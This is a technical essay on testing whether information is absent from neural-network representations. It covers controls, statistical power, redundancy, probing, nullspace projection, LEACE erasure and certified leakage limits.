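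The control has to use the same kind of representation as the test. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) tested a system that trains a language model partly on an untrusted server and protects the vectors it sends there. A probe that tried to recover the text's tokens from the protected vectors did no better than a constant guess. On unprotected vectors from the same point in the network, it was about 24 percentage points more accurate than the constant guess. But the probe failed on unprotected vectors from a different version of the system. If that had been the only control, nobody could have told whether the protection worked or the probe was useless.

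A positive control usually contains a strong signal, as the digits 5 to 9 did for Cloud and colleagues' certificate, so passing it doesn't show that the decoder would find a weak one. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) makes the same point about physiological measurements. The study's positive controls passed and it found no effect in individual participants, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

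Researchers can measure a test's sensitivity by implanting signals of known strength. Politis and Pappas leaked a chosen share of the tokens into the vectors. The probe's advantage over a constant guess was 0.35 percentage points when either 2% or 4% of the tokens leaked, 0.98 points at 6%, and 4.19 at 10%. The system failed their privacy test if the upper confidence limit on this advantage exceeded one point, which first happened at 6%. Passing the test is therefore evidence against a leak of this kind that affects 6% of tokens or more, but not against one that affects 2%. Log loss hardly changed until the leak was very large, although it can be more sensitive than accuracy to other kinds of leak.

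The implanted signal also needs to resemble the leak researchers worry about. Su and Zhang implanted signals in data for predicting what drones intended to do. They could detect signals aligned with the features their decoder used, but they missed signals at right angles to those features, even ones with a correlation of 0.80 with the target. Someone testing the bottom half of Cloud and colleagues' encoding could copy a faint version of one top-half number into it, then hide another number in a product of two coordinates, and train new certificates on each version. The weakest signal of each kind that the certificates reliably detected would show what the original test could have missed.

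### False alarms, seeds and "chance level"

Null benchmarks check how often the test reports information falsely. Researchers can test whether part of a representation reveals a property at all by shuffling the property's labels among the examples and repeating the whole procedure, including training and the choice of weights. A simple shuffle is not enough to test whether the part adds something to other information, because it also breaks the relationship between the part and that other information. Liang and colleagues compared real routing with shuffled routing on their null benchmark. The original accuracy rule produced 308 false detections in 1,920 comparisons of neural-network probes, compared with 27 when they chose weights by log loss.

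Null data can also show that researchers have miscalculated chance. In a later experiment by Sion, the two puzzles in each pair had opposite correct answers, and the planned measure was how often a decoder got both right. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. But a decoder that guesses one answer at random and gives the opposite answer to the other puzzle gets both right 50% of the time without any information. Simulations revealed the problem before the experiment, and the scoring changed to accuracy on individual puzzles.

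Results also vary with the seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Across nine seeds, Politis and Pappas found that an attack using the gradients sent to the server had an advantage of between 0.65 and 1.50 percentage points, so a single run could have been quite misleading. Accounting for variation between runs can also increase the smallest difference that a study can detect. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, could detect a difference of 0.9 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) 80% of the time when it pooled the videos, but only a difference of 1.5 points when it treated each of the three training runs per condition as one observation. Cloud and colleagues' use of 20 runs is a strength in this respect.

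Reports of failed decoders often describe performance only as "at chance level", without stating how much the test could have missed. If a classifier gets exactly half of 1,000 balanced held-out examples right, the upper 95% limit on its true accuracy is 52.6%. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 50.8%. This limit applies only to the classifier tested and doesn't rule out that better training would have produced a more accurate one.

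The results of implanting signals should therefore appear next to it. For the first setting in the table, researchers could report that the linear test detects a 0.005-nat signal along one coordinate about 95% of the time, but a 0.001-nat signal only 16% of the time. Researchers usually aim for a detection rate, or power, of at least 80%, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses this target to judge how many examples a comparison of probes needs. It is better to calculate power before the experiment. Su and Zhang found that, with 22 groups of 8 examples and a strict threshold, they could expect to detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. The largest correlation they observed was 0.08, which their test had almost no chance of detecting.

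### Why the result holds only for the data tested

A decoder's expected loss is an average over the inputs researchers chose to test, so information about a few unusual inputs hardly affects it. Suppose a representation reveals a patient's sex only if the patient has a condition that affects one person in 1,000. The leak is complete for those patients, but it averages at most 0.0007 nats over all patients, which even the most sensitive test in the table would usually miss. A test set of 5,000 patients would include about five with the condition. Researchers would have to collect data from more patients with the condition and test those patients separately to find the leak.

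Information can also be absent in one population and present in another, even with the same encoder. Suppose one number in a representation is 1 if either the patient has a disease or the scan came from scanner B, but not both, and 0 otherwise. If a hospital uses scanners A and B equally often, and the choice of scanner has nothing to do with the disease, the number is independent of the diagnosis, so no decoder, however powerful, could predict the diagnosis from it. At another hospital, where 90% of the scans come from scanner A, the same number matches the diagnosis 90% of the time.

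The test can also miss information that is encoded only when the inputs change. Cloud and colleagues' encoder has to recognise a 3 to keep it out of the bottom half, and its training data contained no rotated digits. It might therefore fail to recognise a 3 lying on its side and encode its shape in the bottom half. A certificate trained and tested on upright digits would not detect this.

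## Which part to test, and where the information is if not there

The argument's fourth premise is that information missing from one part of a representation, but readable from the whole, must be in the rest. This assumes that information is always in one part or the other, but it can also be spread across both parts, present in each, or readable only from their combination.

### The choice of axes

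Let y be a digit's slant, measured from the average, and let n be the thickness of its strokes, measured the same way. Suppose that y and n are independent and have equal variance, and that the encoder produces

z₁ = (y + n)/√2

z₂ = (y − n)/√2

A linear decoder given only z₁ or only z₂ can explain half the variance in the slant. If y and n are also normally distributed, no other decoder of a single coordinate does better under squared loss. A decoder given both coordinates can recover the slant exactly, because y = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

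Someone who tests the two coordinates will conclude that each holds part of the slant. But the diagonal direction (1, 1) holds all of the slant and nothing about thickness, while (1, −1) holds only the thickness. So whether the slant sits in one dimension depends on which axes are used to describe the same representation. A linear probe on the whole representation can't distinguish between the two pairs of axes, because it can undo any rotation by adjusting its weights.

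Cloud and colleagues had good reason to test blocks of coordinates, because their training favours encodings that line up with the coordinates. Their masks act on individual coordinates, and their L1 penalty is lower for values stored along a single axis. A value of 1 adds 1 to the penalty when stored in one coordinate, but about 1.41 when stored along the diagonal of two. Many networks are trained without such masks or penalties, so a block of their coordinates may be a fairly arbitrary part to test.

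### Copies

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, considers a representation that stores a yes-or-no property twice, h = (y, y). Deleting either coordinate leaves the other, so y remains fully recoverable. A decoder's success on one half of a representation is therefore not evidence that the other half lacks the information.

Trained networks contain a lot of repetition. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to sort photographs into ten categories using the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's last layer before the output. A probe given a random 20% of the numbers came within 5% of the accuracy of one given all of them. Large enough random subsets did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most.

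The amount of redundancy depends on the task and the width of the layer. Nanda and colleagues could discard about 90% of the numbers for the ten categories of photographs and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, but they could discard only about 20% for 102 kinds of flowers. Redundancy also fell considerably when they retrained the network with a narrower layer, so an encoding of 32 numbers may be much less redundant than a layer of 2,048.

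Some representations of text are even more repetitive. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the first eight of about 4,000 numbers in each vector, and two of the models they tested lost very little accuracy at classifying texts. Choosing the numbers at random gave similar results. Performance dropped more on retrieval, which means finding a particular document among many. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports a similar difference for compressed vectors. Several models kept at least 99% of their classification score with less than 0.1% of the original storage, but at 0.01% all five lost more than half of their retrieval score.

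If a probe can read a broad category from a chosen tenth of a layer, that is weak evidence that the tenth is special, because a random tenth might do as well.

### Information that only the whole contains

The fourth premise fails outright when neither half contains the information alone. Let y be a secret bit and r a random bit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the two halves of the representation be

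z₁ = y XOR r

z₂ = r

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. As in the earlier example of two numbers, each half alone carries no information about y, but the two together determine it. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, compare this kind of information to an encrypted message and its key. They call it "synergy" and use "redundancy" for information that several parts share.

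A restricted decoder's failure on z₂ correctly indicates that z₂ reveals nothing about y, and the full decoder's success is genuine too. Yet it would be wrong to conclude that y is in z₁. A weaker conclusion does hold, because mutual information obeys the rule

I(z₁, z₂; y) = I(z₂; y) + I(z₁; y | z₂)

The last term is the information z₁ adds about y once z₂ is known. If z₂ alone contains no information about y, this term equals all the information about y in the whole representation. The top half, z₁, is therefore needed to recover the information, but it may not be enough without z₂.

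Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact XOR, but a milder version is more plausible. Suppose the top half stores slant plus thickness and the bottom half stores only thickness. If slant and thickness are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the bottom half carries no information about slant, the top half explains half its variance, and the two halves together determine it. Someone who tested only the bottom half and the whole would attribute all the variance in slant to the top half, which explains only half of it alone.

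For two parts, Ehrlich and colleagues give the relation

I(z₁, z₂; y) − I(z₁; y) − I(z₂; y) = synergy − redundancy

The left side is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for two copies of a bit and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the XOR code. A representation that copies one bit and splits another with XOR gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so a result of zero doesn't show that both effects are absent. Separating them requires a further definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several.

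Ehrlich and colleagues used one such definition to calculate how many neurons an observer has to see together, on average, to get a piece of information about an image's category. In networks trained on MNIST and on small photographs, this number fell during training and from one hidden layer to the next. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that training makes category information available from smaller groups of neurons. But the networks used very coarsely rounded values, and the result covers only the categories they were trained to predict. The number of terms in the calculation also grows from 7,579 for five neurons to over 7.8 million for six, so larger layers require approximations.

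### What one part adds to another

Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. The usual approach, training one probe on each and subtracting the scores, can mislead when the two contain different information. For example, a representation might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Such words are a minority, so a probe on this representation would score worse than a probe given only the word, even though the representation contains information the word does not.

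Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

added information = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

B is the baseline, φ is the representation being tested, and the brackets mean that the probe receives the two concatenated. The second probe receives zeros in place of φ. If Perf is the negative log loss of the best probe in a family V, the difference between the two scores is the usable information that φ adds to B.

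Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's layers, using its input word vectors as the baseline. When they scored each layer separately and subtracted the baseline's score, the first layer above the input had an advantage of 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to the word vectors, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So about half of the apparent drop between the layers came from information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger language model, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked persisted into much deeper layers than subtraction suggested.

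For a split representation, the bottom half can serve as the baseline and the top half as φ. If y is a fair coin toss and the decoders are powerful enough, the results in bits are:

| How the representation stores y | Bottom half alone | Top half alone | Top half added to bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top half only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A copy in each half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Split between the halves by XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |

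Testing the bottom half and the whole can't distinguish the first row from the last. Conditional probing can't either, and it gives zero for the copies even though the top half contains all of y. Testing therefore also requires a decoder trained on the top half alone.

The choice of decoder still matters. A linear probe can't decode the XOR code even from both halves, so it would give zero in all three columns of the last row. The opposite error is also possible, because adding an input can help a limited probe merely by making the baseline's own information easier to use, as Liang and colleagues showed with their example of O and O².

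### Iterative nullspace projection

The parts discussed so far were halves chosen in advance. To find the part that holds a property, researchers often train a probe and treat the direction of its weights as the property's location. If that were right, deleting the direction would remove the property from the representation.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start from the observation that one deletion is often not enough. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats it:

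1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representation.
2. Find the classifier's nullspace, which consists of all the directions at right angles to its weights. Moving a vector in these directions doesn't change the classifier's scores.
3. Project every vector onto the nullspace. The classifier now gives every input the same scores.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

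For a yes-or-no property, each round deletes one direction. If w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the projection is

z′ = z − (w · z)w

A small example shows why the first round can leave so much behind. Suppose y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a representation stores it in two coordinates, z₁ and z₂. Each equals y plus independent normal noise, with variance 0.1 in z₁ and 0.4 in z₂. The best linear probe gives z₁ four times the weight of z₂, and it is right 99.98% of the time. Deleting its weight direction, (4, 1), leaves only z₁ − 4z₂. This combination still contains y, since y − 4y = −3y, and a new probe is right 88% of the time.

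Deleting a different direction would have worked in one step here. The average vectors for the two values of y differ in the direction (1, 1). Deleting that direction, a method called mean projection, leaves z₁ − z₂, in which the copies cancel. According to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and it changed the rest of the vectors less.

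Ravfogel and colleagues ran those 35 rounds on vectors for words with masculine or feminine associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The deletion therefore removed what a linear classifier could use but left most of the distinction recoverable by a slightly more flexible decoder. The researchers expected this, since they designed the method to defeat only linear classifiers.

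### Refit after every deletion

Many studies delete only the direction that the first probe found. Jiang tested what this leaves behind in small networks that track something as they read a sequence, such as how deeply brackets are nested or whether the number of 1s so far is odd (the parity task). After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained of the vectors.

In the first layer of a transformer, the accuracy for bracket depth was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In the last layer of Mamba, a type of network that updates a running state, the accuracy for parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across all the small networks and tasks, 58 of 60 runs stayed within 0.02 of their original accuracy. Yet on the bracket task, the same deletion reduced the networks' own accuracy by close to a third. It had damaged the form of the depth information that the networks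 use, but the information was still in the layer.

The old probe would have suggested that the property was gone, because the deletion makes its scores constant by design. This resembles Elazar and Goldberg's result, where a fresh classifier recovered information that the adversary no longer detected. Training a fresh probe after each deletion takes little compute and is necessary to know whether the remainder lacks the property.

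Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to delete whole subspaces. The most striking results came from two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after further training on parity. Jiang measured the damage as a share of each model's advantage over guessing:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Deleting the subspace gave an average relative loss of 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces of equal size. Each model's subspace clearly contained information about parity that the random ones did not. Deleting a single probe direction had caused a loss of only 0.02% for Mamba on the same task.

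Each average covers four training runs, which vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. Jiang also limited the deletion to 256 of the layer's 768 directions, and probe accuracy fell to chance within that limit in only 4 of the 16 runs across both models and tasks. On parity, new probes were still right 53.8% of the time for Pythia and 63.5% for Mamba, so even a third of the layer's directions didn't always hold everything a linear probe could use.

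A linear probe can miss information that remains after part of a representation is deleted. In one run with a small Mamba, Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer. A new linear probe then identified the parity correctly 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but the network still solved the parity task as well as before. No later layer could have supplied the answer from elsewhere, so the remaining vectors must still have contained the parity in some form that the probe missed.

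### Compare with random parts of the same size

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how well BERT could predict words after iterative projection had removed a grammatical property from its vectors. Deleting a large part of a representation does damage regardless of what that part contains, so they compared each deletion with deleting the same number of random directions.

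Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and added mean projection and LEACE, a closed-form method of linear erasure. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after iterative and mean projection:

| Property and method | Directions | Accuracy after deleting the property | Accuracy after deleting random directions |
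|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations, iterative | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech, iterative | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Broad parts of speech, iterative | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Grammatical relations, mean | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech, mean | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech, mean | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the two largest deletions left almost no information of any kind (the 779 directions can't all be independent). The fall from 94.1% to 8.7% is not strong evidence about grammar, because deleting random directions lowered accuracy even more. The smaller deletions are much more informative, because deleting random directions barely affected accuracy in those cases.

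Jiang had the same problem on the bracket task. For Pythia, deleting the probe's subspace gave a relative loss of 0.92, but deleting a random subspace of the same size gave 0.42. In the small networks, whose layers have 128 dimensions, Jiang got a clearer comparison by stopping at 32 directions. The transformer's relative loss was then 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones.

Restricted decoders need the same comparison, even though they delete nothing from the network. Cloud and colleagues could have trained certificates on random sets of 16 of the 32 numbers, each with about eight from the top half. Low errors on the digits 0 to 4 would have shown that 16 numbers are enough to draw those digits, and that the bottom half fails because of which numbers it contains. High errors would have suggested that the bottom half may fail partly because it has only 16 numbers.

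Testing a single random part is not enough, because the result can depend on which part is drawn. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) kept only randomly chosen directions from language models' vectors. With as few as three directions, performance could match that of the full vector or fall far below it, depending on which directions were chosen. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) plots the results of many random deletions for models that match images with text. Removing the directions identified as noise had no effect on accuracy, whereas removing the same number of random directions usually reduced it, although one model improved slightly.

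The vectors may also vary more or less along random directions than along the chosen ones. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, they varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting the probe's direction changed them very little. Jiang therefore also tested random directions whose variance was within 20% of that along the probe's direction. Deleting any of these had almost no effect, so variance does not explain the damage where deleting the probe's direction caused it.

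### Test the part and its complement

Even a deletion that passes these checks can mislead researchers who examine only what it removes or only what it leaves. Rozanova and colleagues studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their dataset, the answer depends on only two features: how the replaced phrase relates to its substitute (for example, "dog" and "animal") and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as negation does.

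Researchers deleted the directions for both features from the final vector of a network that did well on the task. A probe's accuracy on the features fell by 44 percentage points, but the network's accuracy stayed within half a point of its original 79.8%. They then deleted the directions that probes had found for the answer itself, and the network lost only 1.6 points, though a similar network lost 16.5.

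Rozanova and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping only the directions the probes had found. Performance rose quickly as they added directions for the answer or for the two features combined, and more steadily than with random directions. The selected part was informative even in networks where deleting it had barely affected performance. The researchers suggest that the vectors are highly redundant and that the deletions removed too little to have an effect.

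To test a claim about where information is located, researchers should train separate decoders on the part, on the rest of the representation and on the whole. If only the decoder for the rest matches the decoder for the whole, that is good evidence that the information is in the rest and not in the part. If the decoders for the part and the rest both succeed, each contains a copy of the information. If both fail while the decoder for the whole succeeds, the information may depend on a combination of the part and the rest, or the two decoders may have trained badly. Intermediate scores, as in the rotated example, suggest that the information is divided between the part and the rest.

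The part and the complement also have to come from the same vector, so a researcher who probes one vector and deletes from another has not tested a part and its complement. This mistake is easy to make. A Mamba layer, for example, returns two vectors that have to be added to get its actual output. Jiang found that storing only one of them gives a vector that differs from the true one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

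### Directions that the output ignores

A part of a representation may hold information even if it has no effect on the network's output. A language model's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix to produce a score for every possible next token, and moving the vector along some directions barely changes any score. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the 5% of directions with the weakest effect, which they call the dark space.

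They gave models a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same sequence again, which models normally learn to copy in context. They replaced each vector's dark component with one from a different sequence, in four neighbouring layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced copying accuracy on the second half almost to zero across a wide range of layers. As a control, they swapped components in other directions, chosen to damage the model's predictions of ordinary text by the same amount, and copying remained largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B.

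The dark space in these layers therefore held information about the earlier text, even though that information would have had little effect on the final matrix's output. Later layers could still move it into directions that the matrix reads. Some of it can be read from one simple measure, the dark component's share of the vector's length, which Kuleshova and colleagues used to score how much the model relies on the text it was given. Combined with a second score for reliance on memory, this score detected unsupported statements about as well as existing methods or better in most of their tests.

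The last layer is a stricter case because no later computation can recover information from directions that the final matrix maps to exactly zero. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, studied these directions. They drew 256 random directions before training, kept only the components that the final matrix maps to zero, and measured how well each predicted the size of the trained network's error on an input.

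In a network that estimates which way surfaces face in a photograph, the average R² rose from 0.017 to 0.052 during training. In a network that fills in missing patches of an image, it rose from 0.001 to 0.010, and in an image classifier it stayed around zero. These values are small, but each comes from a single direction chosen without knowledge of the errors. A decoder trained on all the ignored directions together could probably recover more.

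The classifier's result is weak evidence that its representation lacks information about errors. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk fitted a linear probe to the whole representation, and its R² rose from 0.005 to 0.189 during training, while the R² for random directions stayed close to zero. They did not report a fitted probe for the ignored directions alone, so how much information about errors those directions contain is still unknown. A fitted probe is the relevant test for anyone who shares the vectors themselves.

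## When absence can be proved

When one decoder fails, an untried one might still succeed. Some theorems rule this out for every decoder in a stated class. The weakest cover only linear decoders, but if the representation is fully independent of the information, no decoder of any kind can recover that information. All these guarantees depend on assumptions, and achieving most of them removes some useful information from the representation.

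### Why equal averages defeat linear predictors

A representation guards a property against a family of predictors if none of them beats the best constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out when this holds for linear predictors, which output b + Az for some vector b and matrix A. They allowed any loss that is convex in the prediction, which means that the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. Squared loss and log loss both qualify. For a property with a finite number of classes, they proved that these conditions are equivalent:

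- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss.
- The average representation is the same in every class.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with every class label.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

It takes only a few lines to prove that equal averages are enough. Let μ be the average representation, and suppose every class has this same average. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For the examples in class c, with loss ℓ, this gives

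E[ℓ(b + Az, c) | class c] ≥ ℓ(b + Aμ, c)

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + Aμ for every z. Averaged over the classes, the linear predictor's expected loss is at least that of this constant predictor, and therefore at least that of the best constant guess.

Conversely, if the class averages differ, moving the weights slightly in the direction of the difference lowers the log loss below that of the best constant guess.

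### The smallest change that works

Belrose and colleagues then found the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. Among all maps that multiply z by a matrix and add a constant, this one moves the vectors the least in mean squared distance:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

The matrix W whitens the vectors, meaning it gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between coordinates. P keeps only the whitened directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the component of z that is linearly related to the property.

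Take the earlier example in which two coordinates each equal y plus noise, with variance 0.1 in z₁ and 0.4 in z₂. The best linear probe gives z₁ four times the weight of z₂. LEACE uses the same weights to estimate y, as 0.8z₁ + 0.2z₂, and subtracts this estimate from both coordinates:

r(z) = (0.2(z₁ − z₂), 0.8(z₂ − z₁))

Both results depend only on z₁ − z₂, where y cancels out. Mean projection also leaves only z₁ − z₂, but it moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2.25, compared with 2.16 for LEACE.

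A concept can be erased with little damage to the rest of the representation. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors to erase information about 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

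### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Suppose a representation is a single number z. In class A, z is −1 for half of the examples and +1 for the other half. In class B, which is equally common, z is always 0. The average of z is 0 in both classes, so z guards the class against linear predictors. For instance, if the target is 1 for A and 0 for B, a predictor that outputs 0.5 + az has a mean squared loss of 0.25 + a²/2, which is lowest when a is 0 and the predictor ignores z. But a decoder that can compute |z| separates the classes perfectly, because |z| is always 1 in class A and 0 in class B.

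Even a linear rule can beat guessing here if the score is accuracy, which is not a convex loss. The rule "A if z is above 0.5" classifies every B and half of the A's correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because it minimises log loss, and its log loss is lowest when it ignores z.

The predictions of a classifier trained on guarded vectors can also reveal the property. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines classifiers, such as a sentiment classifier, trained on vectors from which gender has been erased. It proves that a linear classifier with two possible outputs leaks no more about gender than the vectors do, provided that the guarantee covers classifiers that make hard yes-or-no decisions. Applying one such classifier to the output of another is equivalent to applying a single classifier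 of the same kind to the original vectors, so the guarantee already covers it.

Equal averages do not meet that condition. In the example above, a later classifier that outputs "yes" when z is above 0.5 does so for half of the A's and none of the B's, so every "yes" identifies an A.

A classifier with more than two outputs can leak the property completely. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, the vectors form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose opposite quadrants share a value of the property and the clusters balance, so the average vector is the same for each value. A four-way linear classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) can still identify the quadrant, and therefore reveal the property. For the point (2, 1), its scores are 3, −1, −3 and 1, so it picks the first quadrant. Each score is a linear function of the vector, but picking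 the highest score is not linear. A classifier that chooses among 28 professions might leak gender in the same way.

### From the fitting data to new data

The LEACE theorem requires the exact class averages, but researchers must estimate them from a sample. The averages of new examples will differ slightly, so some linear information can remain in those examples.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces labelled with attributes such as smiling. They applied LEACE to vectors from four image networks. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image network. Small neural networks used as probes averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

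When the original signal is strong, the squared difference between the class averages that remains after applying LEACE is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to fit LEACE. Fitting LEACE on more data therefore reduces what a linear probe can recover, but not the nonlinear information that a neural network can recover. A linear probe's score on the fitting data is not evidence about either kind of information, because LEACE determines that score in advance.

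### Limits on how much a code can hold

If the encoder's output is limited to k bits, no decoder can recover more than k bits of information about anything from it. This holds without any assumptions about the data.

Such a limit restricts how much information the code holds, but not which information. The bottom half of Cloud and colleagues' encoding has 16 numbers of 32 bits each, so it can hold up to 512 bits, more than 150 times the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit.

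With a one-bit code, a decoder can make only two different guesses about which digit an image shows. Each guess can be right for at most a tenth of all images, so the decoder can't name the digit correctly more than 20% of the time. But one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease. A size limit can therefore prove that a detailed picture is missing, but not that a particular yes-or-no fact is missing. The exception is a code that carries less than one bit on average, which in practice means adding noise or sending nothing.

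Suppose the encoder clips each number to between −1 and 1 and then adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance N. The variance of each number before the noise is at most 1, so Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits the information in each number to

½ log₂(1 + 1/N) bits

With a noise variance of N = 1, the 16 numbers together carry at most 8 bits. With N = 3, the limit is 3.32 bits, which is almost exactly enough to identify a digit. Reducing the limit to 0.1 bits requires a noise variance of about 115, which would also destroy nearly everything else in the representation. Even 0.1 bits could let someone answer a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 68% of the time. The limit applies to a single noisy copy, so an attacker who averages several copies, as in *FairNVT*, may learn more.

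### Certificates that cover every classifier

Using a small code and measuring what it reveals can give a tighter guarantee. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) builds an encoder from a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so a decoder only has access to which cell a person is in. Researchers can then calculate the best possible decoder's performance without training one.

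Suppose the decoder has to guess which of two groups a person belongs to. Let p₀(i) and p₁(i) be the shares of the two groups that fall in cell i. The best decoder guesses the group with the larger share, which gives a balanced accuracy of

½ Σ max(p₀(i), p₁(i))

If there are two cells and the first contains 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the best balanced accuracy is (0.6 + 0.6)/2, or 60%.

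Jovanović and colleagues were mainly interested in fairness, so they turned this into a limit on how differently any later classifier can treat the two groups. Suppose a classifier approves 70% of one group and 40% of the other. Guessing that everyone it approves is in the first group and everyone it rejects is in the second gives a balanced accuracy of 65%. The gap in approval rates can therefore be at most 2b − 1, where b is the best possible balanced accuracy. In the two-cell example, the largest possible gap is 20 percentage points.

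The true shares are unknown, so the method puts confidence intervals around the sizes of the groups, the mix in each cell and the average over the cells, set so that the final limit holds with 95% confidence. This works for any distribution and any classifier, as long as the examples are independent draws from the population the claim is about. The earlier argument that no sample can rule out a label scattered over a trillion cells does not apply here, because there are few enough cells for most of them to contain many examples.

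One of the representations Jovanović and colleagues tested came from health records, with patients divided into two groups by age. An ordinary classifier trained on it had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the certified limit was 39.1. They then trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds, half of them to make the gap as large as possible, and all stayed under the limit. This limit means that no decoder can guess the age group with a balanced accuracy above about 70%. No number of failed probes could establish that, but 70% is still well above the 50% expected from chance, so the result doesn't prove that information about age is absent.

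In the main experiments, the most accurate classifiers trained on these representations were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the original data. The loss of accuracy is often larger when someone reuses a representation for a task it was not built for. The certified limits can also be loose. In two of five such tasks, representations chosen to keep the measured gap below 20 points had certified limits above 70 points.

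Cloud and colleagues call a trained decoder a "certificate", but a trained decoder doesn't limit how well other decoders could do. To get such a limit for the bottom half of their encoding, they could round that half to a small set of codes and count how often each code occurs with each digit. The limit would then apply to every decoder that receives only the rounded code.

### What full independence costs

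Perfect erasure requires the edited representation to be independent of the property, so that no decoder of any kind can do better with it than without it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much other information can survive. Let X be the original vector, A the property, and Z the edited vector, computed from X without access to A. Then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(X|A)

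The equality holds because Z depends on A only through X. Perfect erasure makes I(Z;A) zero, so Z can retain at most H(X|A) bits, the uncertainty about the vector that remains once the property is known. By the same formula, every bit retained above H(X|A) adds at least one bit of leakage about A.

The original vector contains H(X) bits, so perfect erasure has to destroy at least H(X) − H(X|A) bits, the information X contains about A. For a yes-or-no property, this is at most 1 bit, so in principle perfect erasure can destroy very little information.

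Suppose there are four equally common vectors, x₁ to x₄, where the first two belong to women and the other two to men. The editor replaces x₁ and x₃ with one new vector, and x₂ and x₄ with another. The result is independent of gender and retains 1 of the original 2 bits, which is the most it can retain while being independent of gender.

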